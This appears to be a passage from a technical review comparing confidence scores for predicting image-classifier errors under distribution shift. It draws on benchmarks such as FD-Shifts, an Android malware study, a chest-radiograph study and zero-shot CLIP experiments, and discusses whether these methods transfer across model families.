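| Training data | What the classifier identifies | Shifts in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animals in photographs from automatic cameras | New cameras; held-out species |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour tissue in microscope images | A new hospital |
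| BREEDS | 13 broad groups of objects from ImageNet | New sub-classes |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, or broader groups of them | Corruption; new sub-classes; images from other datasets |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes | Corruption; images from other datasets |
| SVHN | Digits on house numbers | Held-out digits; images from other datasets |

The corruption tests apply 15 kinds of damage at five strengths each. The test sets contain 85,054 images from the new hospital and 42,791 from the new cameras.

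Each dataset has two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The convolutional network is small for SVHN, and has 13 layers for the CIFAR datasets and 50 for the other three. Most results average five training runs, but the convolutional results average ten runs on Camelyon17 and two on BREEDS.

The study compares twelve scores for the convolutional networks: the MSP, softmax entropy, the largest logit, ConfidNet, five scores based on Monte Carlo dropout, two based on DeepGamblers training, and one from a network with an extra output trained to estimate its confidence. It compares nine scores for the transformer, including the Mahalanobis distance. It also corrects a rounding error that would have put the MSP at a disadvantage.

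These are some of the results for the convolutional networks, given as AURC × 1,000, so lower is better:

| Test images | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers, MSP averaged over dropout | DeepGamblers, own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 54.8 | 101 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 72.7 | 88.8 |
| Camelyon17, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
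| Camelyon17, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 273 | 218 |
| BREEDS, familiar sub-classes | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 7.05 | 11.0 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | 175 | 173 | 176 | 167 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.39 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 82.3 | 88.8 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. These baselines include both the maximum softmax probability and its dropout average. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, no score was best everywhere in a benchmark on medical images under shift either.

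ConfidNet's results varied widely between datasets. On Camelyon17 it beat the MSP at both the familiar hospitals and the new one. On iWildCam it did worse than the MSP, with an AURC more than twice as high whether or not the cameras were new. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on iWildCam (76.0% and 76.2%), so the difference came from ConfidNet's ranking of its predictions by confidence, which had an AUROC of 71% against 89% for the MSP.

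The clearest reversal is on Camelyon17. DeepGamblers training with a dropout-averaged MSP had less than half the AURC of the plain MSP at the familiar hospitals, but almost twice as much at the new one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 65.2%, while the ordinary network's fell from 94.0% to 73.9%. If its normalised AURC had matched the ordinary network's at the new hospital, this lower accuracy would have produced an AURC of about 200, so the remaining 73 points come from a worse ranking.

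This reversal is a good reason not to choose an estimator based on ordinary test images alone. It is weaker evidence against DeepGamblers, because results on Camelyon17 vary a lot between training runs and the test covers only one new hospital. On BREEDS, DeepGamblers had the lowest AURC both before and after the shift.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout averaging lowered AURC from 93.0 to 81.4, mainly by raising the classifier's accuracy from 72.8% to 75.0%. Its AUROC was almost the same as that of the plain MSP. ConfidNet ranked first on AUROC, with 87.8% against 86.6% for dropout averaging, but its AURC was worse than dropout averaging's because its classifier made more errors.

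### More failures or a worse ranking?

The accuracy and AUROC of the plain MSP show what each shift does to the two classifiers:

| Shift | Classifier | Accuracy, before → after | AUROC, before → after | AURC × 1,000, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | Convolutional | 76.2% → 73.2% | 89.1% → 90.3% | 62.3 → 69.5 |
| | Transformer | 72.8% → 74.0% | 86.5% → 89.0% | 86.1 → 70.6 |
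| Camelyon17, new hospital | Convolutional | 94.0% → 73.9% | 89.2% → 71.2% | 10.1 → 143 |
| | Transformer | 99.6% → 83.4% | 98.1% → 78.6% | 0.09 → 62.5 |
| BREEDS, new sub-classes | Convolutional | 92.7% → 63.6% | 93.8% → 78.0% | 8.19 → 175 |
| | Transformer | 97.9% → 75.9% | 94.3% → 78.2% | 1.89 → 105 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Convolutional | 94.3% → 72.8% | 93.7% → 86.5% | 5.62 → 93.0 |
| | Transformer | 98.8% → 93.2% | 94.9% → 92.8% | 0.95 → 9.77 |

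New cameras did almost no harm, and the transformer did better on them. The new hospital and the new sub-classes caused more failures and made them much harder to rank. Corruption lowered the convolutional network's accuracy about as much as the new hospital did, but lowered its AUROC much less. These effects differ too much to support a general statement about how well a score works under distribution shift.

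The transformer had a lower AURC than the convolutional network on every dataset except iWildCam. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this advantage to higher accuracy rather than better ranking. On the new sub-classes in BREEDS, for example, the transformer was 12 points more accurate, but the two AUROCs were almost identical. This comparison also favors the transformer, because BREEDS takes its photographs from ImageNet, which was used for pretraining, so the "new" sub-classes were probably not entirely new to it.

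Even with pretraining, the transformer predicted its failures much less well at the new hospital in Camelyon17. With dropout averaging, its AURC × 1,000 was 0.05 at the hospitals seen in training, slightly better than the 0.09 for plain MSP. At the new hospital, it rose to 304, compared with 62.5 for plain MSP, as accuracy fell to 60.5%. The dropout version also used a learning rate three times as high, so dropout may not fully explain the difference.

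### Where outlier detectors win

FD-Shifts also includes two scores from research on outlier detection, the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance. Here are their results with the transformer, again as AURC × 1,000:

| Training data | Shift | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Far new classes (CIFAR-100) | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far new classes (house numbers) | 456 | 452 | 470 |
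| SVHN | Near new classes (held-out digits) | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near new classes (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| iWildCam | Near new classes (held-out species) | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| BREEDS | New sub-classes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corruption | 9.77 | 10.4 | 16.0 |

Outlier scores do best when the images belong to none of the classes. They can also help a convolutional network. On CIFAR-100 mixed with images from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, the largest logit had a lower AURC than the MSP (270 against 321). When a correct label still exists, the MSP usually does better, often by a wide margin.

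Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage of outlier scores already disappears on new classes that resemble the training classes, with SVHN as the only exception. In their results, however, the Mahalanobis distance also had the lowest AURC of all nine scores when the transformer, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, had to separate the two datasets. It ranked last on the held-out species of iWildCam.

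Scores in different columns of the original iWildCam results may not be directly comparable. The dropout-averaged MSP has a much lower (better) AURC than the plain MSP, 163 against 267, but a slightly lower (worse) AUROC. Each training run holds out a different random 40% of the classes, so the test sets for these two scores probably contained different shares of new-class images. The plain MSP and the Mahalanobis distance were tested with the same share, so comparing them is safer.

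When a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on images of house numbers, disagreement between dropout passes detected the new classes with an AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 96.2% for the average entropy of the separate passes. In theory, disagreement should be good at this task because it is meant to reveal what the model has not learned, while average entropy is meant to measure noise in the data. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that these scores do not separate the two types of uncertainty in practice.

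A distance can still help under shift when combined with the MSP, as in the score from *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Tuned only on ordinary ImageNet images and tested on five networks, that score matched or improved the MSP's excess AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The largest gains came on natural shifts, including ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often misclassify. On ImageNet-A, adding the distance from the predicted class helped every network, but adding a distance from the training data as a whole worsened one vision transformer's ranking.

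The count of 382 includes ties. It also comes to 77 shifts per network, which matches 15 corruptions at five strengths plus two natural shifts. If that is the breakdown, most of the successes are on corrupted images, where the gains were smaller.

### Two scores and two thresholds

If outlier scores are better at finding new classes and the MSP is better at finding other failures, a system could use both, as Li and colleagues propose in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They introduce two metrics for evaluating a system with a threshold on each score, using test sets that mix ordinary images with outliers.

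DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") combines the precision and recall of accepting a prediction:

- precision = accepted correct predictions / all accepted predictions
- recall = accepted correct predictions / all ordinary images

DS-F1 = max over both thresholds of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Every accepted outlier counts as a failure and lowers precision. Recall can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, so a network with 77.3% accuracy can have a DS-F1 of at most 87.2%, even with perfect confidence scores.

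DS-AURC extends AURC in the same way. At each coverage, it uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest selective risk. Coverage here means the share of ordinary images accepted, not the share of all inputs.

Li and colleagues paired the MSP with 18 other scores. The classifiers were an 18-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the near outliers came from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far outliers included handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table shows the best result among all the pairs, with F1 in percent and AURC multiplied by 1,000:

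| Ordinary images and outliers | F1, MSP alone | Best DS-F1 | AURC, MSP alone | Best DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.42 | 67.67 | 203 | 196 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.03 | 59.16 | 368 | 313 |
| ImageNet, near | 70.55 | 70.70 | 241 | 226 |
| ImageNet, far | 79.05 | 79.60 | 98 | 77 |

Combining the MSP with the best second score lowered AURC by 15% to 21% for far outliers but only by 3% to 6% for near ones. The gains in F1 were small except for far outliers on CIFAR-100. The best second score also changed from test to test, so no single system could achieve all of these gains.

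With near outliers, a better training recipe improved failure prediction more than adding any second score to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The recipe, Li and colleagues' SURE+, uses stronger image augmentation and averages the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-100 with near outliers, it raised the F1 of the MSP alone from 67.4% to 70.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 77.3% to 81.7%, which explains at least part of the improvement.

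Both metrics are optimistic because their thresholds are chosen on the evaluation data. Adding a second score can never make either metric worse, since a threshold low enough to accept everything removes that score's effect. DS-AURC allows even more tuning, with a new pair of thresholds chosen at every coverage. Even pairing the MSP with itself slightly improved the CIFAR-100 result for near outliers, from 202.6 to 202.4, although applying two thresholds to the same score is equivalent to applying only the stricter one.

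Li and colleagues made one small test of thresholds chosen in advance. They set them on CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 and then applied them to CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. The second score was ReAct, an outlier score that caps unusually large features:

| Rule | F1 with thresholds chosen in advance | F1 with thresholds chosen on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4% | 27.2% |
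| ReAct alone | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using both scores was still best, by about one point, but choosing the thresholds on the test set added almost six points to the result for the pair. The best MSP threshold for the pair was 0.93 on the first mixture and 0.37 on the second, so an operator who doesn't know which outliers to expect is unlikely to set it well.

### Thirty months of malware

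Android apps change constantly, partly because malware writers try to avoid detection. Herzog and colleagues built AURORA, a framework for measuring how reliable confidence scores remain as apps change. Their main dataset has 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, with about nine harmless apps for every malicious one.

Each classifier first trains on apps from 2021. Every month, it labels the new apps, and analysts then provide the true labels for the 400 it is least sure about. The classifier trains on these before the next month. The study reports results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024, averaged over five random seeds.

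It covers 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score. Half of them are shown here, with F1 for malware detection, excess AURC × 100, and AUROC averaged over the first and last six months. The last column shows how F1 changes when the system withholds its least confident predictions, with a threshold meant to withhold 400 a month:

| Classifier and score | F1 | Excess AURC × 100 | AUROC, first → last six months | Change in F1 from withholding |
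|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD (reinforcement learning), MSP | 43.5% | 5.41 | 0.74 → 0.62 | +0.1 points |
| DeepDrebin (neural network), MSP | 38.5% | 4.53 | 0.72 → 0.65 | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin, conformal score | 38.4% | 4.70 | 0.71 → 0.61 | +7.0 |
| Random forest, class probability | 37.8% | 4.99 | 0.72 → 0.64 | −13.0 |
| HCC (neural network), MSP | 39.1% | 5.36 | 0.64 → 0.65 | −13.3 |
| HCC, similarity to training apps | 39.1% | 7.12 | 0.62 → 0.48 | +4.1 |
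| CADE (neural network), MSP | 38.3% | 7.04 | 0.54 → 0.59 | −35.5 |
| CADE, distance from class centres | 38.3% | 8.20 | 0.56 → 0.51 | +4.2 |

The best detector, DRMD, did not have the best ranking, nor did it when analysts labelled only 50, 100 or 200 apps a month. Every classifier lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month, and AUROC also declined for 13 of the 16 combinations. None of the scores placed more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 least confident predictions, although all beat random selection, which would catch about 12%.

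CADE's distance score shows a problem with outlier labels outside image classification. The score rates predictions as more likely to be wrong the farther they lie from every class centre. Among the 1% of predictions closest to a class centre, however, 16.8% were wrong, compared with about 8% overall. A new malicious app that closely resembles harmless ones can be misclassified without being an outlier.

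In the last column, DeepDrebin with the MSP loses F1 when it withholds predictions, even though it has the best excess AURC. F1 does not count correctly accepted harmless apps, but it falls when the system withholds a correct detection of malware. Scores that assign the lowest confidence to borderline detections therefore remove many of the right answers that F1 counts. For HCC, both rows use the same predictions, and the score with the worse error ranking gives the better F1 after withholding. Someone who cares mainly about catching malware would choose a different score from someone who cares about both kinds of error.

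The workload was also hard to control. Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold every month from the scores of the previous six months, without using labels. The target averaged 11.7% of arrivals, but the actual rate ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the score.

On three older malware datasets, F1 was mostly stable or rising, so the decline in F1 was much less general than these results suggest. Yet on one of these datasets, confidence scores became less reliable even as classification improved. With 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

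Because the classifiers keep learning from new labels, the study can't fully separate the effect of changing apps from the effect of retraining. It also assumes that analysts' labels arrive immediately and are always correct, though neither is certain in practice.

### Chest radiographs at a new hospital

The study most directly relevant to clinical practice is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026). The researchers trained a 121-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both on 21,834 radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, each classifier predicted whether up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, were present, for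 a total of 303,768 predictions per classifier.

The study compares three signals. The margin, which corresponds to the MSP, is the distance between the classifier's output and its threshold for reporting a finding. Agreement measures how little the output changes when the radiograph is mirrored. The third signal uses a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. It is the share of the heatmap inside the chest divided by the share of the image the chest takes up. If errors occur when the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image, this ratio should be lower for those errors.

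The main test covers the findings that the classifiers reported as present, so each failure is a false alarm. Between 47% and 66% of the reports were false alarms, depending on the classifier and the site. These are the results for the convolutional network:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| AUROC of the saliency ratio | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
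| Change in AUROC from adding the ratio to the other two signals | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

For the last row, Chapagai and colleagues fitted the combination on half of the NIH test patients and left it unchanged for the other sites. At NIH, reports with heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the combination gave the ratio a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such reports were more likely to be right, so the negative weight worsened the ranking. The vision transformer gained less than 0.005 at every site. Even when the researchers refitted the combination with labels from each hospital, the ratio did not improve false-alarm detection.

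The reversal may be due more to the mix of cases than to how the network processes images. Within single findings, the ratio performed close to chance at both NIH and the Hanoi hospitals. Label quality also differs, because software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the labels at the other sites. Some of the apparent false alarms at NIH are therefore probably correct, so it is hard to tell whether the margin works better in Hanoi.

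The margin was modestly useful for filtering out false alarms. Keeping only the half of the convolutional network's reports with the largest margins lowered the share of false alarms in Hanoi from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest saliency ratios lowered it only to 50%.

Thresholds for reporting a finding transferred much worse than rankings did. Certified thresholds similarly lose their guarantee when the data changes. At Stanford, the convolutional network still ranked radiographs with fluid in the lungs above those without it reasonably well, with a classification AUROC of 0.83. But with the threshold set at NIH, it detected less than 1% of the Stanford cases with fluid, compared with 42% at NIH. Across all findings, the published counts imply that it detected about 46% of those present at NIH and 30% of those present at Stanford.

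This also changes how far a doctor can trust a negative answer. About 3.4% of the network's "not present" decisions at NIH were wrong, compared with 11.3% at Stanford, where the findings were also more common. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before using such a classifier at a new hospital.

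## Do results transfer across model families?

Suppose a hospital replaces a convolutional network with a vision transformer and wants to keep its method for catching errors. Whether the method "transfers" can mean three things:

- Refitting: the hospital trains or tunes the method again for the new classifier, and it still works.
- Reuse: the estimator fitted to the old classifier also works on the new one's predictions, without any change.
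- Stable ranking: the method that did best on the old classifier also does best on the new one.

Some methods transfer to a new classifier only after refitting. ConfidNet, for example, can be refitted to a new image classifier, but reusing it unchanged makes little sense. As *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) describes, ConfidNet takes its input from a late layer of the classifier. Another network's features have different meanings, even if there are equally many of them. The Mahalanobis score has the same limitation. On tabular data, the trust score uses only the classifier's predicted label, so there is nothing to refit.

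Existing benchmarks mostly test whether a method works when refitted to each new model, and whether the ranking of methods stays stable across models. They rarely test directly whether a method fitted to one model can be reused on another. Lahoti and colleagues trained a new Risk Advisor for every classifier, and Jaeger and colleagues fitted their scores separately to convolutional networks and transformers.

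### One score on 523 classifiers

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no fitting, but how well it works depends on the network. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. ViT-L/16-384, a large vision transformer, had the highest AUROC, and EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with an accuracy of about 86%, had the lowest.

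This gap matters most to users with strict limits. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of images it was most confident about. It reached 95% accuracy at 80% coverage, a level that EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached at any coverage. Only vision transformers could answer more than 30% of the images with 99% accuracy. (All these coverages are read off the test set.)

Training method also made a difference. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to copy the class probabilities of a teacher. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether their training included distillation. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and its median gain was larger than that of any other training technique they examined, including adversarial training and pretraining on a larger dataset. Students improved even when their teachers were much worse at ranking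 errors. In one set of models, each student was a pruned copy of its teacher, with some parts removed, and still did better than the original. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement.

Galil and colleagues do not establish why distillation improves the ranking. The improvement is a little surprising, because label smoothing also replaces hard labels with softer ones and usually harms the ranking. One possible reason for the difference is that label smoothing softens every label equally, while a teacher gives more even probabilities to ambiguous images than to clear ones.

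### Is it the transformer or the training?

The advantage of vision transformers depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Galil and colleagues compared seven recipes, and only three produced outstanding results. Pretraining can't explain the difference, since one of the three successful recipes used none. Scale doesn't seem to explain it either. Plex L, a large modified transformer pretrained on four billion images and designed for good uncertainty estimates, had an AUROC of 87.7%. Eighteen ordinary vision transformers did better, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters.

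Galil and colleagues name batch size as the only remaining possible explanation. The three successful recipes used 4,096 images per training step, and the other four used 2,048 or fewer. But their comparison of the recipes shows two other differences that could explain the result. The three successful recipes used dropout without CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. The other four used CutMix without dropout.

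They consider advanced augmentation an unlikely explanation because some successful recipes did not use it. That shows only that good results don't require it. It could still have harmed the other four recipes, and CutMix is closely related to mixup, which lowered AUROC in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Seven recipes are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The effect of size also varies between families. These are rank correlations between AUROC and two properties of a network, its number of parameters and its accuracy:

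| Family | Networks | Size and AUROC | Accuracy and AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, successful recipes | 31 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| XCiT (another transformer), distilled | 28 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| XCiT, not distilled | 28 | −0.79 | −0.68 |
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.70 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Accuracy and AUROC are therefore strongly correlated within some model families, but in opposite directions, even though their correlation across all 523 networks is near zero. Someone who tests a small EfficientNet-V2 and deploys a large one may get a worse ranking than expected. XCiT is the most informative case because its two rows share an architecture and differ only in distillation.

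Some of the more extreme correlations in the study are weak evidence because several families have only four networks. With four networks, a perfect positive or negative correlation appears by chance one time in twelve.

One result did hold across the MobileNet and VGG families. Monte Carlo dropout had a lower AUROC than the plain MSP in all 11 networks tested. However, Galil and colleagues scored the dropout predictions by entropy, so they changed the score as well as adding dropout. For VGG-16, the AUROC fell from 86.6% to 85.0%. Cattelan and Silva found that switching from the MSP to entropy without dropout lowered the same network's AUROC from 86.6% to 85.6%. More than half of the apparent harm from dropout may therefore come from the choice of score.

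### Repairing the scores before comparing the networks

Cattelan and Silva, whose study first appeared in 2023, object to judging networks by the raw MSP. A network's logits may separate failures from correct predictions quite well even if the softmax function turns them into a poor score. They tried more than 20 post-hoc methods, which leave the classifier unchanged, on 84 ImageNet classifiers. The best one was the logit normalisation described earlier, which subtracts the mean μ from each of an image's logits and divides the largest centred logit by the p-norm of all the centred logits:

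g(x) = (max_k z_k − μ) / (Σ_j |z_j − μ|^p)^(1/p)

The p-norm in the denominator is the p-th root of the sum of the centred logits' absolute values, each raised to the power p. To choose p, Cattelan and Silva try the whole numbers from 0 to 10 on labelled held-out images and keep the one with the lowest AURC. If the new score is not clearly better than the MSP, they use the MSP.

A made-up example with 1,000 classes shows the effect. For image A, the predicted class has a logit of 6 and every other class has a logit of 0. For image B, the top two classes have logits of 8 and 7.5, and the rest have logits of 0.

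| | MSP | Normalised score, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A (no close rival) | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Image B (one close rival) | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The MSP ranks image B higher because image A's 999 unlikely classes together hold 71% of the probability, even though each has less than 0.1% and none is a plausible second answer. The p-norm raises the centred logits to the fifth power, so logits near zero add almost nothing to it, and the only competing class that matters is image B's close second. The normalised score therefore ranks A higher, which is an improvement if the small probabilities are a side effect of training rather than a sign of real doubt.

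Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained most were underconfident, though they had expected to correct overconfidence. They also found that networks with many MSPs close to 1 already tended to rank their errors well. They suspect label smoothing and mixup are the cause, but haven't confirmed it.

Lowering the temperature also reduces the influence of unlikely classes. At a temperature of 0.5, the MSP would be 0.99 for image A and 0.73 for image B. This explains why the best methods in the study all helped the same networks. It also fits Galil and colleagues' finding that temperature scaling mainly helps networks with a fitted temperature below 1.

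### The best score depends on the network

The results for two networks show that the ranking of methods is not stable. The numbers are normalised AURCs, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.597 | 0.197 |
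| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalisation is the best of these scores for EfficientNet-V2-XL, reducing its normalised AURC by 62%, but it makes the ranking worse for VGG-16. Even the untuned gap between two logits is far better than the MSP on EfficientNet-V2-XL and worse on VGG-16. The largest logit alone performed poorly on both. Results from only one of these networks could therefore lead to the wrong choice of score for the other.

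The results of temperature scaling also depend on the metric used to choose the temperature. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the usual choice, which optimizes calibration, gives only about a third of the AURC improvement that the best temperature for AURC gives.

Over all 84 networks, 58 gained clearly from normalisation. For the other 26, none of the methods had a clear advantage over the MSP.

### What remains of the architecture effect

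After tuning, networks with similar accuracy ranked their errors about equally well. Five networks with an accuracy between 83% and 84% are typical:

| Network | Kind | Normalised AURC, MSP | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Convolutional | 0.298 | 0.165 |
| RegNetY-32GF | Convolutional | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Convolutional | 0.300 | 0.158 |
| MaxViT-T | Mixed | 0.225 | 0.162 |
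| Swin-V2-S | Transformer | 0.233 | 0.158 |

Normalisation reduced the range from 0.075 to 0.008. It also removed most of the gap between the best and worst networks in the study by Galil and colleagues. It raised the AUROC of EfficientNet-V2-XL from 0.77 to 0.87, while ViT-L/16-384 had 0.885 without needing it. After tuning, RegNetY-128GF, a convolutional network, matched ViT-L/16-384 with a normalised AURC of 0.147.

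Cattelan and Silva conclude that accuracy almost entirely determines how well a tuned network performs in selective classification. They support this with a nearly perfect rank correlation between accuracy and AURC, but the normalised results are more convincing. AURC includes accuracy by definition, and the accuracies range from 57% to 89%, so the correlation would almost certainly be high as long as no network had a badly broken confidence score.

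The results also don't rule out a small advantage for transformers. At an accuracy of about 77%, the tuned normalised AURC was 0.167 for the transformer ViT-L/32, compared with 0.180 for Inception-v3 and 0.187 for DenseNet-161, which are both convolutional. At about 80%, a ViT-B/16 trained with one of the successful recipes had 0.157 with the plain MSP, while EfficientNet-B2 had 0.171 after tuning. Cattelan and Silva treat gains above 0.01 as worth reporting, so these differences are too large to dismiss, but they are small compared with the effect of tuning on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

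So the 523-classifier study remains a good guide for anyone using the MSP unmodified. It is a much weaker guide to which architecture has the most informative logits. It is also unclear whether distillation would still help after the same repair.

### What the tuning data cost

The main experiments used 5,000 labelled images to choose p, but far fewer are enough because p is the only parameter to tune and has only a handful of possible values. Averaged over the 84 networks, normalisation lowered normalised AURC by 0.0686 with 5,000 images, 0.0680 with 1,000 and 0.0672 with 500, which is one image for every two classes. A version that kept the softmax function and tuned a temperature as well as p lost more of its gain with fewer images. Its average gain fell from 0.0680 with 5,000 images to 0.0584 with 500.

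These averages are slightly optimistic because they count a loss, or a gain below 0.01, as zero, which assumes the user always knows when to keep the MSP. With few labels, a user will sometimes choose wrongly. A user who also wants a certified risk limit will need more labels.

The tuned value of p did transfer to corrupted images. Cattelan and Silva tuned p for a ResNet-50 on ordinary images, then tested the model on corrupted ones. At the second of five corruption levels, its accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. Withholding the least confident predictions restored accuracy to 81%, at 52% coverage with the MSP and 59% coverage with the normalised score.

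### Can one estimator serve two classifiers?

Cattelan and Silva fixed the exponent p at 5 or 6 for all 84 networks and got an average gain of 0.0681, almost the same as when they tuned p separately for each network. The exponent therefore transfers well, but choosing whether to normalise at all still requires labelled data for each new network, because the MSP did as well or better on 26 of the 84.

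Han and Zhang (2024), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, tested reuse more directly. They trained 324 error predictors, separate networks that learn from a particular classifier's mistakes to predict whether it will misclassify an image. Each predictor also learns to copy the classifier's probabilities. The classifiers were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Han and Zhang trained the predictors on ordinary images, corrupted images or adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause an error. They then tested every predictor on the other classifier without retraining the predictor.

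Most of the predictors did about as well on the new classifier as on the old one. Han and Zhang infer that the two classifiers tend to make similar mistakes when trained on the same images. If so, the predictors probably learned to recognize images that are hard for both architectures.

This is encouraging for reuse, but the predictor that transferred had only modest skill. Han and Zhang average the share of correct predictions recognised as correct and the share of failures recognised as failures, so guessing scores 50%. On ImageNet, their best predictor scored 70.4% for the classifier whose errors it was trained on, compared with 65.1% for a threshold on the MSP, 61.6% for the trust score and 59.3% for ConfidNet. These scores depend on each method's threshold, so unlike AUROC, they don't measure how well each method ranks correct predictions above failures.

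A better predictor could lose more accuracy when reused on another classifier. A perfect predictor of the ResNet-50's errors would flag 23.9% of ordinary ImageNet images, but the transformer gets only 18.9% wrong, so at least a fifth of the flags would be false alarms. A hospital that changes its classifier can also use the new classifier's MSP without training another predictor, so a reused predictor is worth keeping only if it beats that score.

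Results from language models are similar. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests how well models from five families judge whether an answer is correct. In one experiment without any training, each of five models judged its own answers and those of the other four. The models had no systematic advantage in judging their own. If this holds more widely, an error predictor does not have to come from the same family as the classifier it checks.

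### Zero-shot classifiers

CLIP, a vision-language model, can classify images without any training examples for the task. It turns the image into one vector and the name of each class into another, usually in a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". It then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. A softmax over the similarities gives class probabilities, and the largest is an MSP in all but name. (Papers on these models call it maximum concept matching.)

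Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, tested error detection for CLIP on 13 labelled datasets. The MSP had an average AUROC of 81.8%, even though CLIP's average accuracy was only 62.7%. Its results on six of the datasets appear below, next to those of Rel-U, a score that learns from labelled data which classes are easily confused:

| Dataset | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Rel-U |
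|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 18.1% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 35.8% | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| DTD (textures) | 43.0% | 77.4% | 81.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 60.1% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 61.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 62.1% | 78.8% | 75.2% |

Lafon and colleagues find that the MSP works less well where accuracy is low, with EuroSAT as their main example. Galil and colleagues find a similar pattern among nine zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet, where higher accuracy always came with higher AUROC. This is a problem because people turn to zero-shot classifiers when they have no labels, so they can't check the accuracy.

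Low accuracy doesn't fully explain this, though. CLIP is only half as accurate on aircraft as on satellite images (EuroSAT), but its MSP ranks the aircraft predictions much better. MSP may do worse on satellite images because they look so unlike most captioned photographs on the web. Which score is better also depends on the dataset, since Rel-U is 12 points better than MSP on EuroSAT and 7 points worse on aircraft.

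Lafon and colleagues propose ViLU, a small network trained to tell CLIP's correct predictions from its failures. It takes as input the image vector, the vector of the predicted class and an image-dependent weighted average of all the class vectors. ViLU had the highest AUROC on all 13 datasets. On ImageNet, it reached 89.5%, compared with 80.8% for the MSP.

A similar network given only the image vector had an AUROC of 78.7% on ImageNet, below the MSP. Adding the predicted class raised it to 88.8%. An image of a container ship is a failure only if CLIP predicts another class, such as "ocean liner", and a network that receives only the image has to infer what CLIP predicted. The predictors of Han and Zhang also receive only the image, which may be one reason their scores were modest.

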